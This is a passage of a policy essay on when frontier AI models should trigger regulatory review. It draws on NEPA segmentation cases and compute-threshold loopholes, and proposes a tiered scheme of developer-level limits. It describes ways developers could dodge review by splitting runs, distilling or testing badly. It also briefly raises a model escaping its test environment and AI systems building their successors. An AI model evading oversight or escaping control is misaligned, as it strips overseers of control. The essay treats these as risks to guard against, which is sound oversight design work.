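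Fixed review schedules also create unnecessary work when little has changed, though they are easier to enforce than event-based triggers. A law could set a minimum schedule and require an earlier review after a large change. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had such a policy in 2024. It aimed to evaluate its AI systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced the performance threshold with separate criteria for context, use and impact. Fourfold and sixfold are both very large increases, so a law meant to trigger early reviews more than occasionally would need a lower threshold.

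### What happens to minor versions now

There is little public evidence on how developers handle minor updates. The most specific rule in Zhu's collection is a footnote in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under this rule, models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantising a model below the High level of danger ordinarily need no additional safety measures. (Distilling means training a model to imitate another, usually larger one, and quantising means storing the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run.) OpenAI's list of twelve changes in that version of the framework did not mention the footnote.

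The rule is sensible for quantised models and for most distilled ones, which are rarely more capable than the model they came from. It is harder to justify for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can improve a particular skill or damage a safeguard. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss give the rule some support here, because the model stayed below High even after hostile fine-tuning. But this was only one model, and others may start closer to High. The footnote also provides no shortcut for updates to OpenAI's most capable models, such as Astra, which are already above that level.

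Anthropic's periodic reports should eventually reflect the effects of minor updates to the models they cover, but the company can change which models the reports cover. When it revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, it changed the comparison that determines when a report covers an internal model. Zhu found this change only in the marked-up copy of the policy that Anthropic published, not in either of its written summaries, and Anthropic did not say in any of the three documents whether the new rule was stricter.

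Under the EU guidelines, a minor version from the original developer is the same model, so officials may receive nothing new unless the developer decides that the change is material. It would help if the developer kept a simple log recording, for each update, the date, the compute added since the last review, the results of a short fixed set of tests and its reason for not seeking another review. A harmless update would take very little paperwork. If the score on the hacking test rose gradually from 50 to 62 percent over three updates, the regulator could see it without waiting for the developer to call the change material.

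## How could a developer avoid a trigger, and what would prevent it?

A developer that keeps each update small may never have to undergo a second review. It can avoid the first in much the same way, by dividing the training so that no part reaches the coverage threshold. NEPA lawyers use the term "segmentation" for dividing one project into parts so that no part triggers review, or so that nobody reviews the whole. American courts have long experience in deciding when several projects are really one.

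For most of that time they relied on regulations from 1978, which listed three kinds of related action for agencies to study together. Actions are "connected" if one automatically triggers another, if one cannot go ahead without the other, or if both are parts of a larger action and depend on it for their justification. They are "cumulative" if their combined effects are significant. They are "similar" if they share timing or geography that makes it sensible to examine them together.

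### A logging road and a gas pipeline

The Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) concerned a gravel road that the Forest Service planned to build into a roadless part of an Idaho national forest so that companies could cut timber there. The agency's environmental assessment covered only the road and found no significant impact. The agency then assessed the timber sales one at a time and found no significant impact from any. Nobody studied the road and the logging together, and the district judge thought that doing so "would require needless speculation".

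The appeals court disagreed and ordered a single impact statement for the road and the timber sales. Its main reason was that the sales could not proceed without the road, and nobody would have built the road "but for the contemplated timber sales", as quoted in *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary from AASHTO, a highway officials' association. The court also cited a letter from one Forest Service official to another, saying that sales in the near future depended on finishing parts of the road early.

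The D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014) was a harder case, because each part of the work was useful once finished. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas company upgraded almost 200 miles of pipeline in four projects. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must approve such pipelines, reviewed each project separately. Environmental groups challenged the third, about 40 miles of new pipe. They said it had cleared 265 acres of forest, and that the four projects together had permanently deforested 628.

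The Commission argued that the third project had "independent utility", meaning that it would have been worth building without the others, because customers had agreed to buy the capacity it added. The court disagreed because all the gas passed through every section, and the company had said in its own application that the third project was cheap because the first had been expensive. The Commission also had no reason for where one project stopped and the next started. The court said this reasoning would have allowed Tennessee Gas to submit the pipeline in hundred-yard pieces.

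Tennessee Gas said it had not known at the start that it would upgrade the whole line. The court accepted that this might be true but still ruled against the Commission, because the connection between the projects was obvious by the time officials reviewed the third one. The environmental groups did not have to prove a plan to evade review.

The projects did have to be close in time. The court said that if the first project had been in service for ten years, the gap would have suggested that the projects were independent. According to an article on JD Supra, a later ruling called it "critical" that all four projects had been under construction or awaiting approval at the same time.

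The court also faulted the Commission for failing to meet its separate duty to study cumulative effects. An agency must consider what a project adds to the effects of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever carries them out. Judge Brown joined only this part of the ruling in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. She thought the segmentation finding could in practice lead only to a better study of cumulative effects, because several of the projects were already finished.

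### The Utah railway and the missing regulations

The U.S. Supreme Court has since given agencies more freedom to leave related projects out of a review. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved the line, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Board should have examined more of the consequences. These included greenhouse gases from refining oil on the Gulf Coast, according to a Federalist Society commentary.

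The Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0. It held that NEPA did not require the Board to study upstream and downstream projects that were "separate in time or place" from the railway. It also told courts to defer to an agency's choices about the scope of a study, and not to "micromanage" those within "a broad zone of reasonableness", as quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*. Five of the eight justices joined this opinion. Perkins Coie argues in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* that the case "breaks little new ground", and reports that the other three justices agreed only with the result.

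The decision does not directly permit an agency to split one project into pieces. A refinery on the Gulf Coast is a different project from a railway in Utah, whereas one company owned all four pipeline projects and one agency reviewed them. But an agency that treats two closely related projects as separate now has a better chance of winning in court.

The regulations behind the older cases are also gone. Earthjustice (2025), an environmental law organisation that opposes the changes, complained that the Department of Agriculture's new NEPA rules omit both the ban on segmentation and the concept of connected actions. The Forest Service, which lost *Thomas*, is part of that department, so it no longer has a written rule against segmentation. Some of the doctrine should survive, because the Supreme Court held in *Kleppe* that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at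 the same time and will have a combined effect on a region. An AI law should still put its rule on divided projects in the statute, where officials can't remove it.

### One project or several models?

The test in *Thomas* works well for AI training. Reinforcement learning cannot start without a base model, and a company that sells only finished assistants would not pay for a base model unless it planned to train it further. Pre-training and reinforcement learning are therefore one project, like the road and the timber sales. Budgets and internal messages would usually show the connection, as the Forest Service letter did.

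The same test also shows what to leave out of a model's total. Suppose a developer makes a coding model and a medical model from one base. Each would be worth making without the other, so the law should add the base's training to both totals but should not add the coding model's reinforcement learning to the medical model's total. It should count everything that went into a particular set of weights, with an exception if the developer later merges the two models or uses one to train the other.

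Timing should matter less than it did for the pipeline. A three-year-old base model still contributes what it learned to a model built on it today, so a developer should not be able to avoid a trigger by waiting for old training to stop counting toward it.

A product can also combine several models, each below the threshold, that pass work between them. Counting each model's training separately would miss any danger that comes from the combination. NEPA's duty to study cumulative effects is a better guide because it applies even to independent projects. A reviewer could test the whole product instead of each model alone.

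The comparison with NEPA has one serious weakness. The Commission had the applications for all the pipeline projects and could easily have read them together. An AI developer whose training runs all fall below the threshold may not have to file anything, so a regulator would have nothing to add up. A rule that counts runs together would have to require developers to keep records, and probably to report runs well below the threshold.

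### Pre-training plus reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the usual American threshold of 10^26, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^26. The law therefore covers the model only if it counts the two stages together.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not say whether fine-tuning counted. California's vetoed SB 1047 seemed to count it only if the starting model was already above the threshold. They proposed counting later training once it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used for the original training, whether in one session or several. The table applies these rules and two others to the example.

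| Rule | Treatment of later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not stated | Unclear |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Counts only if the starting model is already covered | Probably not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Adds all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Adds all training towards a lower threshold, 10^25 | Covered before reinforcement learning starts |
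| Pistillo and Villalobos | Adds training above 15 percent of the original | Covered, because the second stage is 22 percent of the first |

The 15 percent figure comes from a calculation about loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. In the research they used, loss varied by about 1 percent by chance, so only a fall of about 2 percent was clear evidence of improvement. Their formula gives the extra computing needed for such a fall:

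0.98^(−1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4 percent more.

This is a reasonable estimate for additional pre-training but a poor one for reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without lowering its loss. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that produced large gains with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. The cut-off also leaves a small gap. If the developer in the example used 1.2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, they would not count because they are only 13 percent of the first stage, even though the total would be 1.02 × 10^26.

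They wanted a cut-off because small-scale fine-tuning is so common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Hobbyists should not have to calculate the compute behind a model they downloaded, but the original developer can keep a running total with almost no effort, so it should not be exempt. The FRONTIER Act's approach of adding up all the compute is simpler and better for developers, while a cut-off could apply to outsiders.

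Even a law that adds up all the compute used to develop a model must define which operations count. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts and then learns from some of them. By the standard approximation, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on one in four of the tokens it generates, each token used for training takes 4 × 2 = 8 operations per active parameter to generate and 6 to learn from. Training is therefore 6 ÷ 14, or 43 percent, of the total. A developer that classified generation as "inference" and left it out could report 0.86 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning instead of 2 × 10^25. Its total for the model would fall to 9.86 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

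The FRONTIER Act counts "computing for" reinforcement learning. This probably includes computing for the model's attempts, though the Act isn't explicit. The EU AI Act's preamble is clearer because it counts computing for any activity intended to enhance the model before deployment and lists generating synthetic data as an example.

### GPT-5 and ordinary engineering

A model can also fall below a threshold without its developer trying to avoid it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much computing AI models use, found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning had become a way to improve a model with less compute than a larger pre-training run would need.

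OpenAI probably did not limit GPT-5's training compute to avoid American regulation. When the model came out in August 2025, President Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 and California had not yet enacted SB 53, so OpenAI had little reason to stay below 10^26 operations. Epoch's estimate shows that a newer and generally more capable model can need less training compute than its predecessor, but it does not show that GPT-5 was below that threshold.

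Most techniques that could help a developer avoid review also have ordinary uses. Companies make small models because they are cheaper to run, and they build data centres abroad because electricity is cheap or chips are available there. A rule that applied only to deliberate evasion would miss most of these cases, and the models would be just as dangerous. The *Delaware Riverkeeper* approach suits AI better because it depended on how the projects were connected, not on why the company had divided them.

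### Learning from an existing model

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, is the hardest technique to address with a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that it sells. Under the FRONTIER Act, training the larger model would still make the company a frontier developer. But the Act requires a report at release only for frontier models, so the company could release the smaller one without a report.

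Counting the computation a teacher model uses to write training text would not help much. A teacher with 10^12 active parameters would need about 2 × 10^24 operations to write 10^12 tokens, or 2 percent of the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. A law could cover any model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could divide the threshold by about ten for models that learn from other models, to match their estimate of how much compute such methods can save. The evidence for dividing by ten is weak. Some of their examples measure how much smaller the new model is, not how much less training it needed, and they acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure savings in compute. In one set of results on reusing earlier models in reinforcement learning, developers needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old model but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass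 it.

A rule that covered every student model trained on a large teacher model's outputs would be too broad. A tiny model that corrects spelling on a phone may have learned from a frontier model, and an outside company that trains on a chatbot's answers can't know how much compute went into the chatbot. A narrower rule could apply only when the same developer or a related company trained both models, and could exempt a student that scored low on a short test of dangerous abilities.

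Developers can also enlarge an existing model by adding untrained parameters and training the result. In the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this took 20 to 76 percent less computation than training from scratch. With a 50 percent reduction, an enlarged model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would match an ordinary one at the American threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the threshold to that level for enlarged models, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. But the reduction depends on the method, and a law with a different threshold for each method would soon be out of date. Congress would also have to write these lower thresholds into the FRONTIER Act, because the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

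### More computing for each request

A developer can also use less computing for training and more for each answer. The model might reason for longer, or produce many attempts and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the standard amount of computing per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computing. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform roughly like one trained with 10^26. The possible reduction in training computing is larger for mathematics and coding.

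None of the three laws they studied counts this computing. They would convert it into an equivalent amount of training and add that to the total, though they admit the conversion varies from task to task. The total would also change whenever the developer altered a setting, so a model could cross the threshold without any further training.

Cost limits this method for mass-market products. If an ordinary request cost one cent, a request with 1,000 times the computing would cost $10. That is too much for casual questions but very little for a criminal trying to break into a bank, or for a company using the model in its own research. A reviewer should therefore test a model at the highest computing setting that anyone will be able to use. Such testing applies only to models that the law already covers, so lawmakers need another way to cover a small model with a large computing budget.

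### Related companies, previews and foreign data centres

A company could pre-train a model itself and have a sister company do the reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act's company-size thresholds apply to the combined revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, so a company gains little by moving spending to a sister company or into a different year.

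The definition of "affiliate" in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives refers to control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court would probably include the subsidiary anyway, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

The bill does not expressly combine affiliates' computing. A sister company that did the reinforcement learning in the earlier example could argue that only its own 2 × 10^25 operations counted, just as a start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model could argue that only its own training counted. The law should count all the training behind a model, whichever company did it.

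A developer could also postpone review by calling a release a preview. To limit this, Congress could end the FRONTIER Act's exemption for testers after a set period, such as 60 days, or as soon as a tester pays for access or uses the model in its own business.

Moving a training run abroad helps a developer avoid review only if the trigger depends on where training takes place. The FRONTIER Act covers models that are "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so it would still cover a model that an American company trained in Norway and sold at home. A law that required review before training would be easier to avoid if it applied only to data centres in the United States. It should also cover runs that American companies or their affiliates carry out elsewhere, though inspectors would still struggle to examine a foreign site without the host country's help.

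### Cloud reports, capability tests and a general rule

Cloud providers could help a regulator notice divided runs. At the 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip assumed earlier, pre-training in the example would use about 62 million chip-hours and reinforcement learning about 14 million. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million, so a provider that reported only customers above that level would not report either stage. Providers would have to report customers at a much lower level, perhaps 10 million chip-hours in three months, and the regulator would have to add up the reports on each customer and its affiliates.

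Such reports would be more useful for pre-training, which usually needs many closely connected chips, than for reinforcement learning, where a developer can generate attempts at several sites. They would show how much computing a customer used, but not what it was for. A developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to report its use, so data centre owners would need to report as well.

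Adding a capability test as a second threshold would deal with most of the remaining methods. The law would then also cover any model that performs as well as a named reference model or shows dangerous abilities in a test, whether the developer used distillation, extra computing per request or a technique nobody has thought of yet. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that compute is harder to manipulate than other technical measures, but it also warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Developers would find it harder to stay below two different thresholds than one.

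Testing every small model would be impractical, so the law could require capability tests only above a lower compute threshold, such as 10^25 operations, or for companies that spend heavily on AI. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 operations by the end of 2024. There are surely more now, but probably still few enough for a regulator to follow. A capability test comes too late to trigger a review before training. A developer could also make little effort to bring out the model's abilities during the test, so an outside tester should repeat some of the tests with fine-tuning and ample computing power per request.

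Lawmakers could also adopt a general anti-avoidance rule, like those in many countries' tax law, that would let a regulator ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to avoid review. The rule would work against a shell company that existed only to own half of a training run, but it would work badly against a shift to reinforcement learning, because the developer could give sound technical reasons and the regulator would have to prove that they were not the real ones. It would also encourage staff to keep thresholds out of their emails, much as Judge Kleinfeld, in the whaling case, feared that officials would hide their preferences. The rule is worth having for blatant cases, provided that developers can ask the regulator in advance whether a planned arrangement is acceptable.

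## Should the developer be reviewed instead of each model?

Most ways of avoiding a trigger work because the law applies the trigger to each model separately. If officials review everything a company is working on, the company gains much less from splitting a training run or using a large unreleased model to teach a small one. NEPA lawyers call this a programmatic review. It covers a whole programme, and narrower reviews of single projects can rely on it. For AI, the programmatic review would cover a developer, and the narrower reviews would cover its individual models.

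### One study for many projects

Under NEPA, an agency can write a single impact statement on a plan or a group of related projects. When a company later proposes one of those projects, the agency writes a shorter study that relies on the first and concentrates on issues specific to the site. Lawyers call this tiering. The 1973 breeder reactor ruling required a statement on the whole programme as well as on each plant.

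Solar power in the American Southwest is a fairly successful example. In 2012 the Bureau of Land Management completed a programmatic statement covering six states and chose 17 zones, about 285,000 acres in all, where it expected solar plants to cause few conflicts. In 2015 the Interior Department approved three plants in one of these zones, near Las Vegas, after shorter environmental assessments. It said the reviews took about ten months, less than half as long as when each project was reviewed from scratch.

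Under the 2023 amendments to NEPA, an agency may rely on such a study for five years without re-evaluating it, unless substantial new circumstances or information affect the analysis. After that, it must re-evaluate the study and its assumptions before relying on it again. Five years would be far too long for AI, since a developer-level review from December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, could be used until December 2026.

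The usual complaint about tiering is that agencies can defer the hard question at each level to the other. A task force of the Council on Environmental Quality acknowledged in 2003 that people saw tiering as a "shell game". *Kern v. Bureau of Land Management* (2002) is an example. Logging traffic in Oregon was spreading a root fungus that killed Port Orford cedars. The Bureau's impact statement for the district did not properly analyse the fungus, and the Bureau argued that it could do so when it planned particular timber sales. Its later assessment of one area left out the wider spread and relied on guidelines that had never gone through NEPA review. The Ninth Circuit found both documents inadequate.

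A tiered AI law could fail in the same way. The developer's reviewer might inspect the sealed environment where it tests models, and note that whether the environment is secure depends on the model inside. The next model's reviewer might then write that the earlier reviewer had approved the environment. Neither would have established whether the new model could escape, a question made more pressing by the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

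### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that a frontier AI law should apply to companies based on their spending, regardless of which models they have trained. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

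They argue that many of the risks come from a company's practices. A foreign government could steal a new training method and build powerful models of its own. An insider could sabotage the systems that monitor every model, or managers could quietly abolish a committee that was meant to prevent such failures. A reviewer who looked only at models would miss these risks. Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. A company might have a capable agent without secret knowledge about biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and each could pass its own review.

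Ball and Ramakrishnan compare reviewing the developer to regulating banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of its maker's actions. American law therefore regulates many financial firms as a whole but reviews drugs individually. An AI model with published weights is closer to the drug, while a hosted model is more like the bank's product because its safety depends on filters and monitoring that the company has to keep running.

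They also argue that model thresholds become outdated quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by California's vetoed SB 1047. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, post-training was generally thought to take about 1 percent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025 observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. Caputo (2025) warned that rules that assume ever larger pre-training runs were losing their basis. That warning now looks somewhat premature, because Anthropic was still planning to pre-train its next model at the end of 2026, but Caputo was right that pre-training alone had become a poor guide to a model's abilities.

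A spending threshold needs fewer technical definitions. Lawyers do not have to decide whether a failed training run counts, or whether the law covers a model because another model produced its design. Spending thresholds also become outdated, though probably more slowly, as chips get cheaper and more companies can afford to spend $1 billion.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. It can't avoid a spending threshold by not looking.

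### A sound company and a dangerous model

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a good reason not to rely on company review alone. Using much the same safety procedures, OpenAI produced GPT-6 Astra, which it released, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had to shelve. A review of the company could have found that it tested its models well, but someone still had to test GPT-6.1 Astra itself.

A spending threshold could also miss small developers. A company that spent $900 million a year would fall outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause, but at the price assumed earlier it could pay for six training runs of 10^26 operations. They accept that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating those. They are more confident about companies that divide their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour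 law already have tests for treating related firms as one, and because there are so few firms at the frontier that an attempt to evade the law would be easy to notice.

Regular reviews also lack an obvious point at which a developer must stop. An official can delay a launch, but a company-wide review due in June does not determine whether a training run can start in April. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also require developers to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or create a substantial risk of severe harm. They consider it a major advantage of their approach that this avoids having to define a "new model". But someone still has to decide which gains are substantial. If the developer decides, the law has the same weakness as one that lets developers decide which updates matter.

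### Audits in current laws and bills

Lawmakers have mostly combined the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it sets heavier duties based on company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The table compares the size tests and regular reviews in the main designs.

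| Law or proposal | Size of developer | Regular review |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Yearly registration and a yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | The same, plus an outside assessment at least every six months |
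| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | Registration, renewed at least every two years |
| Anthropic's draft bill | In its June framework, AI revenue above $500 million a year or AI research spending above $1 billion a year, for developers of very large models | Regular review by registered outside evaluators |

The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory that spent $20 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would therefore not qualify. It would not have to undergo audits, register or provide summaries of the risks of internal use, though it would have to report serious incidents. Review at release is least useful for this kind of company. Anthropic's framework would cover it, because meeting either test is enough. *Unpacking the Great American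 Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the sponsors' June draft relied on revenue of at least $500 million a year. Adding a spending test made sense, but the Act should have required developers to meet only one of the two.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives distinguishes an audit from an assessment. The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily, subject to any minimum standards officials set. The assessment, required every six months and only for very large developers, checks whether the company's framework and practices are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is surprisingly loose because an assessor could accept a large risk if the developer made a convincing case for even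 larger benefits.

The assessments would also start late. Officials would have 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and a developer would then have to hire an assessor within a year of the first suitable one receiving a licence. Even if officials licensed one on the day they finished the rules, a developer could wait 545 days, or about 18 months, before hiring it. The first report might take another six months.

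An unfavourable assessment would not automatically stop a model. The developer would have 14 days to describe the corrections it had made or planned, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether they were enough. Under the bill, officials must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might make some corrections compulsory. Otherwise, the main way to stop a model is an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce, who must find that the catastrophic risk is imminent. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

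This leaves a wide gap between a worrying report and an emergency. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the bill's system of outside assessors, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The advocacy group ARI goes further in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, complaining that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The FRONTIER Act comes close, because it at least requires someone to judge whether those practices are adequate.

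Illinois may never get to carry out its audits. Trahan's office says the July text was meant to displace state laws like SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, though her November rewrite would spare the stricter ones.

Anthropic's bill has a similar gap between finding a problem and stopping a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft that the company shared with members of Congress. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models and have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found certain imminent risks. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape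 from its developer's control.

By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for more. Common Dreams reports that his outline for legislation would put evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company and let the government block models that independent tests find unsafe. It also suggests that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.

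The rewritten FRONTIER Act would address the same concern. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, developers would have to make disclosures and undergo audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors and people do little of the work. Reviewing the developer makes particular sense here because several models may share the work. If one wrote the training code, another produced the data and a third graded the results, a reviewer who examined only one of them might not notice how little the staff were doing.

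The July text already requires assessors to examine how very large developers use models internally, so the new duties might matter most for companies in the tier below, though that is hard to confirm without the full text. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

### A tiered scheme

None of these designs uses the company review to decide which models need a closer look. A law could do this in four steps.

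1. **Review the developer.** An outside assessor examines what the company's models have in common, such as security, test environments, monitoring and the record of past incidents. The assessor also tests the company's most capable model in full. The regulator then sets limits within which the company can work.
2. **Check each model against the limits.** Before using or releasing a new or changed model, the developer measures it and files a short signed statement. If the model is within every limit, the developer can go ahead after a few days.
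3. **Review any model that exceeds a limit.** The model gets a full review, and the developer waits for the result. If the regulator approves the model, it also decides whether to change the limits.
4. **Renew the limits.** They expire after six months, or sooner if an incident or new finding undermines them.

The limits would cover compute, capabilities, permissions and safeguards. The figures below are illustrative and relative to the last fully reviewed model.

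| Limit | Example | When the developer would know it had been exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No more than one third above the reviewed model's total | Before training, from the forecast |
| Capabilities | No more than 7 percentage points above the reviewed model on a fixed set of dangerous-ability tests | When it tests a checkpoint |
| Permissions | No release of weights, and no model may start a training run without a person's approval | Before it grants the permission |
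| Safeguards | They must block at least 90 percent of attacks in a named test | When a test or an outsider finds a failure |

Suppose the reviewed model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and completed 50 percent of the tasks in a hacking test. The company may then raise the total to 1.6 × 10^26 operations and the score to 57 percent without another full review. An update that brings the total to 1.3 × 10^26 and the score to 52 percent needs only the short check. A later round of reinforcement learning takes the total to 1.5 × 10^26, still within the limit, but raises the score to 61 percent. That version needs a full review before anyone uses it for work. Publishing the weights of the earlier update would also require a full review, even though the model has not changed.

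Exceeding a limit therefore triggers review, whether the company calls something a new model, an update or a preview, and the law does not have to choose one stage of development at which every review begins. The limits also mark when to stop, which a regular audit can't do. A developer chooses to exceed the compute and permission limits, so the law can require review beforehand. If a planned run would exceed the compute limit, the reviewer could examine security before training and capabilities once there was a model to test. Developers don't choose to exceed the other two limits, so they would have to pause or restrict the model when they learned they had exceeded one.

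This scheme would address several of the earlier problems by requiring developers to get separate permission to connect a model to the internet, open a fine-tuning service or let a model work on its successors. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days could apply to letting a model work on its successors without delaying its release to customers.

The capability limit brings back the perverse incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, because a developer could avoid a full review by testing badly. The tests should therefore be compulsory and fixed in advance, and an outsider should repeat some of them. The compute limit should count repeated computations and abandoned branches of training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could otherwise hide substantial parts of their work.

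The assessor should end the first review with a list of unanswered questions, and each short check should have to resolve those that apply to the model, so that a developer cannot avoid a question by shifting it between reviews. If the assessor writes that the test environment is safe only for models that cannot find new software flaws, the next check has to establish whether the model can find them. A mistake in the first review would still affect every model that relied on it, which is a good reason to let the limits expire quickly. The limits would combine a calendar with triggers tied to change, whereas Anthropic's own policy replaced such triggers with a calendar.

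The scheme saves work only if most models stay within the limits. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer launches about 13 models a year. If each needed a 30-day review, one team would spend 13 × 30 = 390 days on them. Suppose instead that a developer-level review takes 45 days and happens twice a year, a short check takes 5 days, and x models need a full review. The total is

2 × 45 + 30x + 5 × (13 − x) = 155 + 25x days.

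With three full reviews, the total is 230 days, about 40 percent less than reviewing every model would take. With ten, it is 405 days, which is slightly more. The limits have to be loose enough to allow ordinary updates and tight enough to identify the models that need full review, and nobody yet has the data to set them with confidence. A regulator could start with tight limits and relax any that repeatedly triggered full reviews of harmless models.

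A company that launches two models a year would need only 60 days of full reviews, less than the 90 days for the developer-level reviews alone. The upper tier should therefore be optional. A small developer whose model exceeded a compute threshold or showed dangerous abilities in testing would get a full review of that model. This also addresses the objection that entity-based regulation lets small companies escape.

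### Who would police the limits?

The developer has to do most of the measuring because it has the logs and the models. But it should not set the limits, because companies have often weakened their own safety commitments with little public explanation. Its staff may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a limit, so the law should require a named executive to sign each statement and hold that executive liable for a false one.

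Licensed assessors like those in the FRONTIER Act could check the statements. The bill gives them access to a company's records, and it lets officials order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial modification. Under a tiered scheme, officials could also order one when a developer reported a model just inside a limit.

The assessors' independence is a concern because the developer would choose and hire them. There may be only about five very large developers. If five assessors compete for them in the kind of market Fathom hopes for, each will have one client on average and could lose its whole business by being strict. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and lets officials revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough. It also protects assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence would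 be the main penalty for carelessness. It would be safer for the regulator to assign assessors and rotate them every couple of years, with developers paying into a common fund.

Evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei proposes, would be more likely to notice a change in permissions. An assessor who visits twice a year may never learn that an agent had access to the training system for three weeks between visits. But people who share an office with the staff they monitor may come to share their assumptions, so someone else should make the final decision on a full review.

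A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members, could also police developers. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering one for AI. Every frontier developer would have to follow its rules, and could appeal against its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. It could probably hire technical staff and revise the limits faster than an agency could. The danger is that the largest developers would write limits to suit their own next models. Government officials should at least set the limits on weapons-related abilities, because those limits may depend on classified information.

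Whoever enforces the limits, a developer that exceeds one without review could lose the short check for a year, so all 13 of its launches would need a full review. That would probably deter a company that competes on speed more than a fine would.

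## What legal basis lets a government review privately built models?

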